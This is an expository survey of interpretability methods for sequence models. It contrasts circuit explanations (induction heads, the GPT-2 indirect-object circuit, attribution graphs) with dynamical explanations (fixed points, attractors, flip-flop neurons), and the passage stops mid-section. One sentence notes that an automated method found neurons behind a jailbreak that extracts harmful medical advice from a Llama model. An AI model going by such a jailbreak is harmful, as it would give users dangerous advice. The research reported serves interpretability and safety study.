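# Dynamical and Circuit Explanations of Sequence Models

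## Sequence models and two ways to explain them

A sequence model takes an ordered series of items and gives an output at each position. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Other sequence models transcribe speech, forecast measurements or serve as models of brain circuits in neuroscience. Engineers choose the architecture and the data, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, sometimes billions of them, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the method the trained model uses to predict, and interpretability research tries to recover it.

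Researchers explain sequence models in two main ways. A *circuit explanation* names components of the network and the connections through which they produce a behaviour, roughly as an engineer explains a radio from its wiring. Most current work on the internals of language models takes this approach, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys it at length. A *dynamical explanation* describes a state, the rule that moves it, and the structures that organise its motion, as a physicist explains a pendulum without listing its atoms. This approach comes from applied mathematics and neuroscience, and researchers have usually applied it to recurrent networks. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two approaches arises only because they were developed on different kinds of network. The rest is real, because the two can lead to different predictions about what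 happens when someone disturbs the model.

### Three update rules

The recurrent network is the easiest of the three model families to write down:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is a vector of fixed length (the *state*), and $f$ is the same function at every step. A simple version is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$, where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has a more complex $f$ with gates that control what enters and leaves the state. In both cases, everything the network retains about the past has to fit into $h_t$.

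A transformer has no such summary. It keeps a separate vector at every token position, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds something to it. With $\ell$ counting layers, and leaving out some rescaling, the rule is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position and scores every earlier key against the current query. It then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. Since every layer only adds, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token embedding plus the outputs of all components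 so far. This additivity makes it attractive to ask what each component contributed. Barez and colleagues trace this way of looking at transformers to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

A state-space model goes back to a fixed-length state, with a recurrence that is linear in it:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

An input from $k$ steps ago has been multiplied by $A$ $k$ times when it reaches the current state, so the powers of $A$ determine how the layer retains past inputs. The nonlinear parts of the model sit between these recurrences. In *selective* versions such as Mamba, $A$ and $B$ depend on the input.

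The model families are more alike than their formulas suggest. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes an earlier framework that puts attention, state-space models and recurrent networks into one recursive form. As a transformer generates text, it carries forward the keys and values of every token so far. But that store grows with the text, while a recurrent network keeps overwriting the same few numbers. Much of the later discussion of memory depends on this difference.

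### Words for contents and words for motion

The units of a circuit explanation are *features*, which are properties of the input or task that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French. Barez and colleagues also require that the structure in the activations that carries a feature both predict the concept and causally influence the associated behaviour. Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, features correspond instead to directions in the space of activations. If a unit vector $\phi$ stands for "French" and $h$ is the activation vector, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the output towards French. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, so that an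 activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while the weak form covers only some features.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a model uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which is tolerable if few are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to undo the overlap by approximating an activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes coefficients $z$, its decoder rebuilds $\hat h$ from them, and training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where the last term pushes most coefficients to zero. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features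 even where there is no superposition, so the success of these methods does not prove that a model uses superposition.

*Activation patching* is the standard causal test. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks how the output changes. If the second output moves towards the first, the copied value contributes to the difference between them. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) counts patching among the methods that measure what individual components contribute, and criticizes such work for mostly studying static snapshots.

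The dynamical vocabulary starts with the *fixed point*, a state that the update rule maps to itself. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) analyse trained recurrent networks around their fixed points, because motion near a fixed point is approximately linear and so easy to study. A fixed point is stable, and is called an *attractor*, if nearby states move towards it. An attractor can also contain many states. In *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks*, Seung argued that a network should store an object that varies continuously as a continuous family of attracting states. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it.

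### One bit as a moving state

Remembering the last bit written is about the smallest task that needs memory. Electronic engineers call a device that does it a flip-flop. One neuron is enough, if its connection to itself has weight 2:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + u_t)$$

The input $u_t$ is zero most of the time. A positive pulse writes a 1, a negative pulse writes a 0, and the sign of $h$ is the stored bit.

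With no input, a fixed point must satisfy $h = \tanh(2h)$. The solutions are zero and about ±0.957, since $\tanh(2 \times 0.957) \approx 0.957$ and tanh is symmetric. Stability depends on the slope of the update rule, which at these points is $2(1-h^2)$. At zero the slope is 2, so each step doubles a small displacement and the state moves away from zero. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of a small displacement. Zero is the border between two basins, with positive states converging to 0.957 and negative states to −0.957.

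If the state is resting at +0.957 and receives a single pulse $u$, the next state is $\tanh(1.915 + u)$. Because tanh preserves sign, the next state is negative only if $u$ is below −1.915. A pulse of −1.5 takes the state to 0.39, and it then recovers through 0.66, 0.86 and 0.94. A pulse of −2.5 takes it to −0.53, and it then continues through −0.78 and −0.92 to the other attractor. A positive pulse of any size leaves the bit unchanged.

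Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used this neuron with any self-weight above 1, and pointed to a critical input size below which no disturbance changes the sign of its state, however long it lasts. For weight 2 that size is 0.533, well under 1.915. Under a constant input of $-u$, the positive fixed point exists as long as the curve $\tanh(2h-u)$ meets the line $h$. As $u$ grows, they last touch where the curve's slope is 1, which means $2(1-h^2)=1$, so $h = 0.707$ and $u = 1.414 - 0.881 = 0.533$.

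For pulses with magnitudes between 0.533 and 1.915, whether repeated pulses flip the bit depends on their timing. One pulse of −1.3 does not flip it, but two in a row do, taking the state from 0.957 to 0.55 and then to −0.20. With one quiet step between the two pulses, the state goes to 0.55, 0.80 and 0.29, and then recovers. This behavior follows directly from the equation, but would be hard to guess from a description of what the neuron is for.

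The nonlinearity is essential. Bengio and colleagues note that a stable linear system has only one fixed-point attractor, at the origin, so a fixed linear recurrence that forgets anything at all eventually forgets the bit. Setting its coefficient to exactly 1 stops the decay, but then every value is a fixed point and nothing pushes errors back: random inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1 add up to a drift of about 1 after a hundred steps. (A selective recurrence can escape this by changing its coefficient when a write arrives.)

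Trained networks, which have many neurons and no designer, can also hold bits in this way. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) treats stable fixed points separated by a nonlinear boundary as a requirement of the one-bit task. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to hold three bits and found a stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations. As they gradually increased the size of one input pulse, the network's path came closer to an unstable fixed point between two memories, then crossed to the other side. This is the single neuron's threshold behavior in a much larger space. However, *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that a trained flip-flop network may hold its state as a sustained oscillation instead of a fixed point.

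### One bit as a lookup

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) gave transformers the same task in text form. Each string alternates between an instruction (*w* for write, *i* for ignore or *r* for read) and a bit. The bit after an *r* must repeat the bit after the most recent *w*, so the string "w 0 i 1 r 0 w 1 i 0 i 0 r" continues with 1.

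A circuit for this needs two layers, because each bit comes one token after its instruction. In the first layer, a head at each bit attends to the previous token and marks the bit with that token's instruction. In the second layer, a head at the *r* uses a query that matches the keys of bits marked as writes. It gives nearly all its weight to the latest of these bits and copies that bit's value into the residual stream at *r*. The output layer turns the copied value into a prediction. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers can represent the task, and that one head in one layer is enough if each write is a single token.

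Most of the difficulty lies in finding the latest write. Liu (2026) points out in *First Passage Attention* that a standard attention score compares one key with the query and ignores the tokens in between, so within that layer a new write cannot cancel an old one. The head has to get its preference for recent writes from information about position. Suppose that a written bit earns a score bonus $M$ and that each instruction-bit pair of distance lowers the score by $c$. If a run of older writes, all carrying the opposite bit, comes directly before the latest one, the latest outweighs them together only if $e^{-c} + e^{-2c} + \dots < 1$, so $c$ must exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. But the same penalty also weakens the latest write as ignored bits accumulate after it. With $M = 50$ and $c$ just above its minimum, the head can reliably hold the bit over a gap of about 70 pairs, after which the recent,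 irrelevant bits can outweigh it. A lower $c$ lets the head reach further back but blurs writes that lie close together.

Other position encodings handle this trade-off differently, and some newer designs change the score itself. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers with its position encoding solve the flip-flop task. *First Passage Attention* lets later tokens lower the score of an earlier key. It was also tested on a harder task, in which later tokens remove some stored items but leave older ones in place. Its one-layer heads learned to rank the remaining items first in 14 of 15 training runs, while ordinary softmax heads with rotary position encoding did not learn this in any run.

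### Noise, deletion and longer inputs

The two accounts differ first in how they treat noise. In the neuron, a disturbance of 0.1 to the resting state shrinks below 0.001 within three steps, and the equation gives the exact size of disturbance at which the neuron stops recovering. In the attention circuit, the written bit is stored at its own position and nothing repairs it. Damage to its value vector carries over to every read before the next write, without shrinking or growing, because each read goes back to the same source. The circuit account also predicts that the content of an ignored bit should make no difference, because the instruction mark keeps the head from attending to it. However, the circuit diagram doesn't show how large a disturbance must be to turn a right answer into a wrong one, which has to be worked out from the weights.

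The dynamical account also helps explain why robustness makes training harder. The contraction that suppresses noise also suppresses the learning signal. Near ±0.957, the effect of a change in the state is multiplied by about 0.17 at each step, which leaves roughly $10^{-16}$ of it after 20 steps. Bengio and colleagues trained the neuron on 20-step sequences in which only the first three inputs mattered, and training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial self-weight was small.

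The circuit account is better at predicting the effects of deletion. It predicts that removing the second-layer head reduces reads to guessing, that patching in the value of the opposite bit at the last write flips the answer, and that patching an ignored bit in the same way has no effect. A fixed-point description of a 1,000-neuron network does not show which neurons could be removed, but it can handle gradual damage. When the single neuron's self-weight falls from 2 to 1.25, the attractors move in to ±0.71, the pulse needed to flip the bit falls from 1.915 to 0.89, and the steady push the bit can withstand falls from 0.533 to 0.08. At a weight of 1, the two attractors merge and the neuron can no longer store the bit.

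The deletion predictions hold for the idealized circuit, but trained transformers seldom match it. Liu and colleagues found complex, redundant attention patterns in models with six layers of eight heads. After they added a training penalty that favours sharp attention, one head matched the ideal pattern, but errors persisted, some of them from heads that attended sharply to the wrong write. In a model with redundant heads, deleting the one that matches the ideal pattern may change little. Barez and colleagues describe the general problem that an analysis can find a real causal pathway without showing whether it is sufficient or only one of several that produce the behaviour.

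According to the attractor account, once the state has settled, a gap of ten thousand steps is no different from a gap of ten. The experiments of Liu and colleagues agree with this, at least on strings of 512 tokens. They trained models on strings in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and tested them on strings with 98% and with 10%. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs. They did not look for attractors inside it, so the result fits the account but doesn't confirm it. The transformers, which had 20 times as much training, made sporadic errors on both kinds of string. Only training on the rare strings themselves came close to eliminating the errors, and even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

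The circuit as drawn wrongly predicts no errors at any length, because its ideal head puts all its weight on the right token. Real softmax attention gives every token some weight, which explains part of the discrepancy. If the latest write scores 6 points above every other bit, it has the weight of $e^6 \approx 403$ of them, and a longer string of opposing bits outweighs it. Random bits mostly cancel, so such failures would be rare and irregular. Liu and colleagues propose this mechanism, called dilution, as one cause of errors over long gaps. On dense strings, confusion between nearby writes is the more likely cause.

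For this task, the dynamical account predicts more. One line of algebra yields the flip threshold, the effect of timing, the result of weakening the connection, the indefinite holding time and the difficulty of training. The circuit account gives comparable predictions only after someone supplies the numbers. *Momentum Attention* (2026) makes a similar point about electronics, where a wiring diagram gives the topology but one still needs Kirchhoff's laws and frequency analysis to find out how the device behaves. The neuron's circuit diagram, one node with a loop and an input, shows every part, but it is the same at weights 2 and 0.9 even though the neuron holds a bit only at 2.

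The circuit account leaves less out. It starts from raw tokens, covers how the model tells a write from an ignore, and follows the bit to the output. The neuron's equation starts from a signed pulse, after the write has been detected and its value determined. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assumed a separate subsystem that works out what to store, and studied only the latch. In a language model, that other subsystem is most of the network. The comparison is also uneven, because the neuron is a complete model with one adjustable weight, whereas the attention circuit is an idealisation of something much larger. A dynamical account would have less to describe in the transformer, since the written bit stays where it is until a read and no state relaxes towards anything from one token to the next.

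## The case for explaining by components and connections

A trained transformer is unusual to study because researchers can see all of it. Anyone with the weights can recompute every number inside the network for a given input, change one, and rerun the rest of the computation. But the complete computational graph is far too large to read, so supporters of circuit explanations want an explanation to pick out the few parts that produce a behaviour, state what each part does, and hold up in experiments that change those parts. Neuroscientists associate a similar view of the brain with Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by specific nerve cells and their connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) divides circuit analysis into four steps: splitting the network into components, describing each component, working out how the components interact, and testing the result.

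### Where to look and what to copy

In a transformer, the obvious component to start with is the attention head. A head has two jobs, and the algebra keeps them separate. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the head adds this vector to position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

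The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, appear only in the weights $A_{ij}$. They determine which positions the head attends to, and researchers call their product the QK circuit. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies from those positions, and their product is the OV circuit. With the weights $A_{ij}$ held fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

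The best-known circuit made of heads continues "A B ... A" with "B". Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, where the model should predict "Sally". The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head looks, at every position, at the token just before and copies its identity forward. The residual stream at "Sally" then holds both "this token is Sally" and "the token before was Aunt". (The first-layer head in the flip-flop circuit marks each bit with its instruction in the same way.)
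2. An induction head in a later layer acts at the second "Aunt". Its query carries the current token, and its keys carry the marks that the previous-token head left. The best match is at "Sally", so the head looks there, and its OV circuit copies "Sally" towards the output.

The induction head can't do this alone. Without the earlier head, the key at "Sally" holds nothing about "Aunt", so the query has nothing to match. Removing the previous-token head should therefore disable even an intact induction head. The circuit should also work for two tokens that never appeared together in training, because it matches identities and doesn't depend on having learned the pair. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, which does not appraise the quality of the studies it covers, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) report that induction heads emerge abruptly during training, along with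 a sharp drop in error. They describe the mechanism as a basic building block of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

Induction is a simple pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach on a task in ordinary English, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scores the right name higher in over 99% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues measured this preference by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". They then worked backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another.

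The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Three duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect the same repetition by another route. Four "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it. Two negative name movers lower the copied name's score, and eight backup name movers do the copying if the main name movers are missing.

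To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences. With only the circuit's 26 heads intact, the model retained 87% of the logit difference. However, the researchers left all the MLPs running, so the 87% evaluates the choice of heads and doesn't measure what the MLPs contribute.

The first gaps appeared in the original paper. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found some whose removal made the two behave very differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, later found that scores for how closely a circuit matches the full model depend heavily on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive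 Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried sentences that repeat both names. An algorithm that rejects the repeated name should fail on these, but the model still did well, using the same heads with some extra connections feeding into them. So the list of parts generalised better than the account of what the parts were doing, although the method is meant to provide both.

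### Graphs for a single prompt

Wang and colleagues needed a sentence template and a fair idea of what to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, argue that guessing the mechanism is often the hardest part, and that simpler tools can test a guess once someone has made it. Their alternative is the attribution graph, which shows which internal features led to one output token on one prompt.

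The method needs parts smaller than heads, because one head may do many unrelated things across different texts. It gets them from a transcoder, a tool that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied to circuit analysis. A sparse autoencoder redescribes a single activation vector, whereas a transcoder imitates what an MLP does from input to output, using features of which only a few are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ for the imitation of that layer's MLP output,

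$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the imitation error and the number and size of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

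Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. In an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They add an error term wherever the copy differs from the original, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the original model's values. The outputs then match exactly, but only for that prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the mechanisms may still differ. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and diverges from the true function elsewhere.

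With attention fixed, every direct path from one feature to another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times a weight, and the edges arriving at a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take absolute values and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of any node on any other over all paths is

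$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

If "say Austin" gets 40% of its input from "Texas", and "Texas" gets half of its input from "Dallas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has strength 0.2. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles into *supernodes*.

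### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features and "capital" features feed "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both feed "say Austin". The graph also has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses the direct and two-step routes at once.

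They fixed their feature groups first, then tested this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce words that weren't capitals. In the most telling experiment, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who only watched the model answer questions could not have known that this edit was possible or where to make it.

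A graph can also show where in the text a step of the computation happens. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, before the second line begins. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green" at each position in turn. The last word of the second line changed only when they did this at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

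Arithmetic gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

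Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the upstream feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but diverged substantially over further layers. These results support short chains reasonably well but give only weak support for long ones. The individual case studies also somewhat favor the method, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Their procedure also holds activations fixed within that range, which makes some of the agreement automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output, as in the Sacramento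 swap.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* informally estimates that attribution graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the paper says that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention fixed. Applied to the "Aunt Sally" text, it shows that "Sally" in the prompt raises the score of "Sally" in the output. It does not show why the head attended to that token, which is the main thing the induction circuit explains. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods did better on this. An attribution graph of the flip-flop task would likewise show the bit being copied but not how the head found the latest write, which is the difficult part.

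The cross-layer design can also hide computation that unfolds over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer has a long chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthen each other. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into a few early features. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does build up its answer over several layers, the graph omits the changes that a dynamical explanation would describe.

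### The method in 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make circuit tracing cheaper and less dependent on human judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether it needs learned features at all. They measure a circuit $C$ by

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,m(C) - m(\varnothing)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,m(M) - m(\varnothing)\,]}$$

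where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit in the graph set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also run the model with only the circuit averaged out, and here a score of 0 is ideal, because it means that nothing outside the circuit can do the job.

On subject–verb agreement ("The parents ... are") in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 MLP neurons came close to both ideals. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons before mixing were about 100 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found raw neurons inferior to transcoder features, but they also judged how easily people and language models could interpret each unit, so the two results don't quite conflict. Neurons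 also have no imitation error, because they are part of the original model. The agreement test is narrow, with four sentence templates and 40 held-out pairs for each.

Labelling and grouping the parts was the slowest step, taking one or two hours per graph. A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates this step. It calculates which input tokens drove each neuron and which outputs the neuron affected, groups neurons with similar profiles, and has language models describe the groups. The system recovered the state-capital circuit. It also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that gets harmful medical advice out of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which researchers could use to steer the model.

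In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method that gives a language model descriptions of the features and asks it to group them. They tested it on 100 two-step questions about capitals, using Google's small Gemma-2-2B, and the method found the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing the features in that state or country's group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The method costs about five cents per small graph. However, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic, and an open-ended search through 1,000 Wikipedia snippets yielded ten graphs for human review, two of which were interesting.

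Other groups have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as words, though human experts still derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds graphs for image generators and compares them with the effects of removing single features, finding median rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69.

### One prompt at a time

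The most serious objection to attribution graphs is that they show how a model handles a particular input but do not directly show its general method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who build such graphs, call them "execution traces" in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds any $x$ and $y$. The review cites separate work suggesting that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show a lookup table of number combinations, because transcoder training preserves information but not its geometric arrangement. Circuits built from templates, like the one in GPT-2, cover more prompts but only one narrow task.

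The usual reply is to collect many traces and look for what they share. The best evidence for this approach is the 97 successes on 100 questions about 50 US states and 50 countries, with the expected intermediate step appearing in nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the Dallas graph was not a fluke. But all 100 questions have the same two-step form, so the result is only weak evidence about how the model retrieves facts in general.

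Merging graphs is also difficult because different prompts may activate different features for the same concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say during" into several more specific features, and larger transcoders made the splitting worse. Grouping features by hand solves this for one prompt, but the groups may contain different features for the next.

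Researchers can also read the weights between features directly, since these do not depend on the prompt. Most are hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have strong connections that play no part in the model's behaviour. Filtering by how often features are active together removes many of these, but it can also discard real connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. The approach worked best on two-digit addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each feature was active. The remaining connections formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59, in which features for particular digits fed lookup features, which fed features for the sum. Researchers can rarely list every relevant input for the other behaviours they want to explain.

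## The case for explaining by states and trajectories

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, because different prompts activate different parts of the network. A dynamical explanation leaves out the parts in order to be more general. It treats the activity of the whole network as one point in a high-dimensional space and describes how that point moves under any input the network might receive.

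In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer defend the *Hopfieldian view*, which explains thought by movement within a *representational space* or by the transformation of one such space into another. The view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network can compute through the joint activity of all its neurons. The alternative, which they call the *Sherringtonian view*, explains thought by the signals that specific neurons transform and pass to one another. They think this view may work for reflexes and other simple behaviour, but not for cognition.

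### Paths through neural space

If someone records 1,000 neurons at once, their firing rates at any moment define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the animal perceives and acts. The path often stays close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The Hopfieldian view holds that the computation happens on that surface and that representations are basins of attraction. On this view, the wiring between particular neurons only explains why the surface has its shape. Barack and Krakauer compare this with explaining that a window broke because it was brittle. The molecular structure of the glass explains the brittleness, but it belongs to a second level of explanation.

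Their main example of the Sherringtonian style comes from experiments in which monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the common direction with an eye movement. The standard explanation follows a signal along a pathway. Neurons in visual area MT respond to motion in their preferred direction. They send signals to neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which add up the evidence for each direction, and the monkey moves its eyes when the activity for one direction reaches a threshold. Recordings seemed to fit this explanation, because LIP activity rises while the dots are moving and peaks just before the eye movement.

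However, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area show no such rise, although the rise appears when researchers combine the activity of many neurons. In a similar task, researchers projected activity from the prefrontal cortex onto two axes, one for the strength of the motion and one for the monkey's choice, and found that the path of the combined state showed the accumulation of evidence. For a Hopfieldian, this path explains the decision, and a single neuron matters only through its contribution to the path. Because the researchers chose the axes to match the task, the projection predictably contained information about motion and choice, so the shape of the path is the more informative result.

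Neuroscientists usually count any signal that carries information and guides behaviour as a representation. For Barack and Krakauer, it must also be about something, be able to be right or wrong, be able to occur without its usual cause, combine with others in systematic ways, and be produced and used by the system itself. Cells that respond to a picture of an aeroplane don't yet meet this standard, but they would come closer if the same activity occurred while someone was planning a trip. Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian view can accommodate representations this rich, but circuit research has produced a fairly good candidate. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku became active before the word had appeared in the poem, and changing them changed the rhyme.

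### Exclusive or

A familiar objection to explaining thought by single neurons is that a perceptron, an early artificial neuron, cannot compute the exclusive or ("either A or B, but not both"), whatever its weights. A perceptron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so with two inputs it can only separate "yes" cases from "no" cases with a straight line. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the two that should give "yes" are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

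Barack and Krakauer accept the objection for perceptrons but reject it for biological neurons. Suppose that neuron C receives A with weight −1 and B with weight +1, and fires when the absolute value of the sum exceeds 0.5. Either input alone makes C fire, but the two together cancel out, so C computes the exclusive or. Researchers have observed single neurons computing this function in the hippocampus and in human cortex, at least in tissue outside the body.

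The rest of the objection is about scale. Barack and Krakauer argue that an animal would need a separate trio of cells for every exclusive-or it might have to compute, which would amount to a giant lookup table. A hundred features already form 4,950 pairs. A population of neurons can avoid this by using more dimensions. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $x + y - 2xy$ equals 1 exactly when their exclusive-or is true. So if some neuron supplies the product $xy$ as a third coordinate, a plane can separate the true cases from the false ones. Neuroscientists say that neurons that respond to combinations like this have *mixed selectivity*. If 24 situations produce 24 linearly independent patterns of activity, a weighted sum with a threshold can sort them into "yes" and "no" in any of the $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible ways.

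This argument shows that one group of mixed neurons can serve a great many tasks, in which case there may be no good answer to what any one of them is for. But it proves less than it seems to, because each way of sorting still needs its own output weights, which are connections, and some neuron still has to compute the product.

There is some evidence that brains depend on these extra dimensions. In one experiment, monkeys saw two images in sequence and later had to recognise or recall them. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, and this difference disappeared when the analysis left out the nonlinear mixing. Barack and Krakauer present the drop in dimensions as part of the explanation for the errors. But the recordings show only that the two occur together, and something else, such as inattention, may cause both.

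### Finding where a network stands still

In a trained recurrent network, researchers don't have to infer the state space from a sample of neurons. They have the exact update rule $F$ and can compute its derivatives. The usual method, which Sussillo and Barak developed, starts with a function that measures how far a state moves in one step:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h) - h\|^2$$

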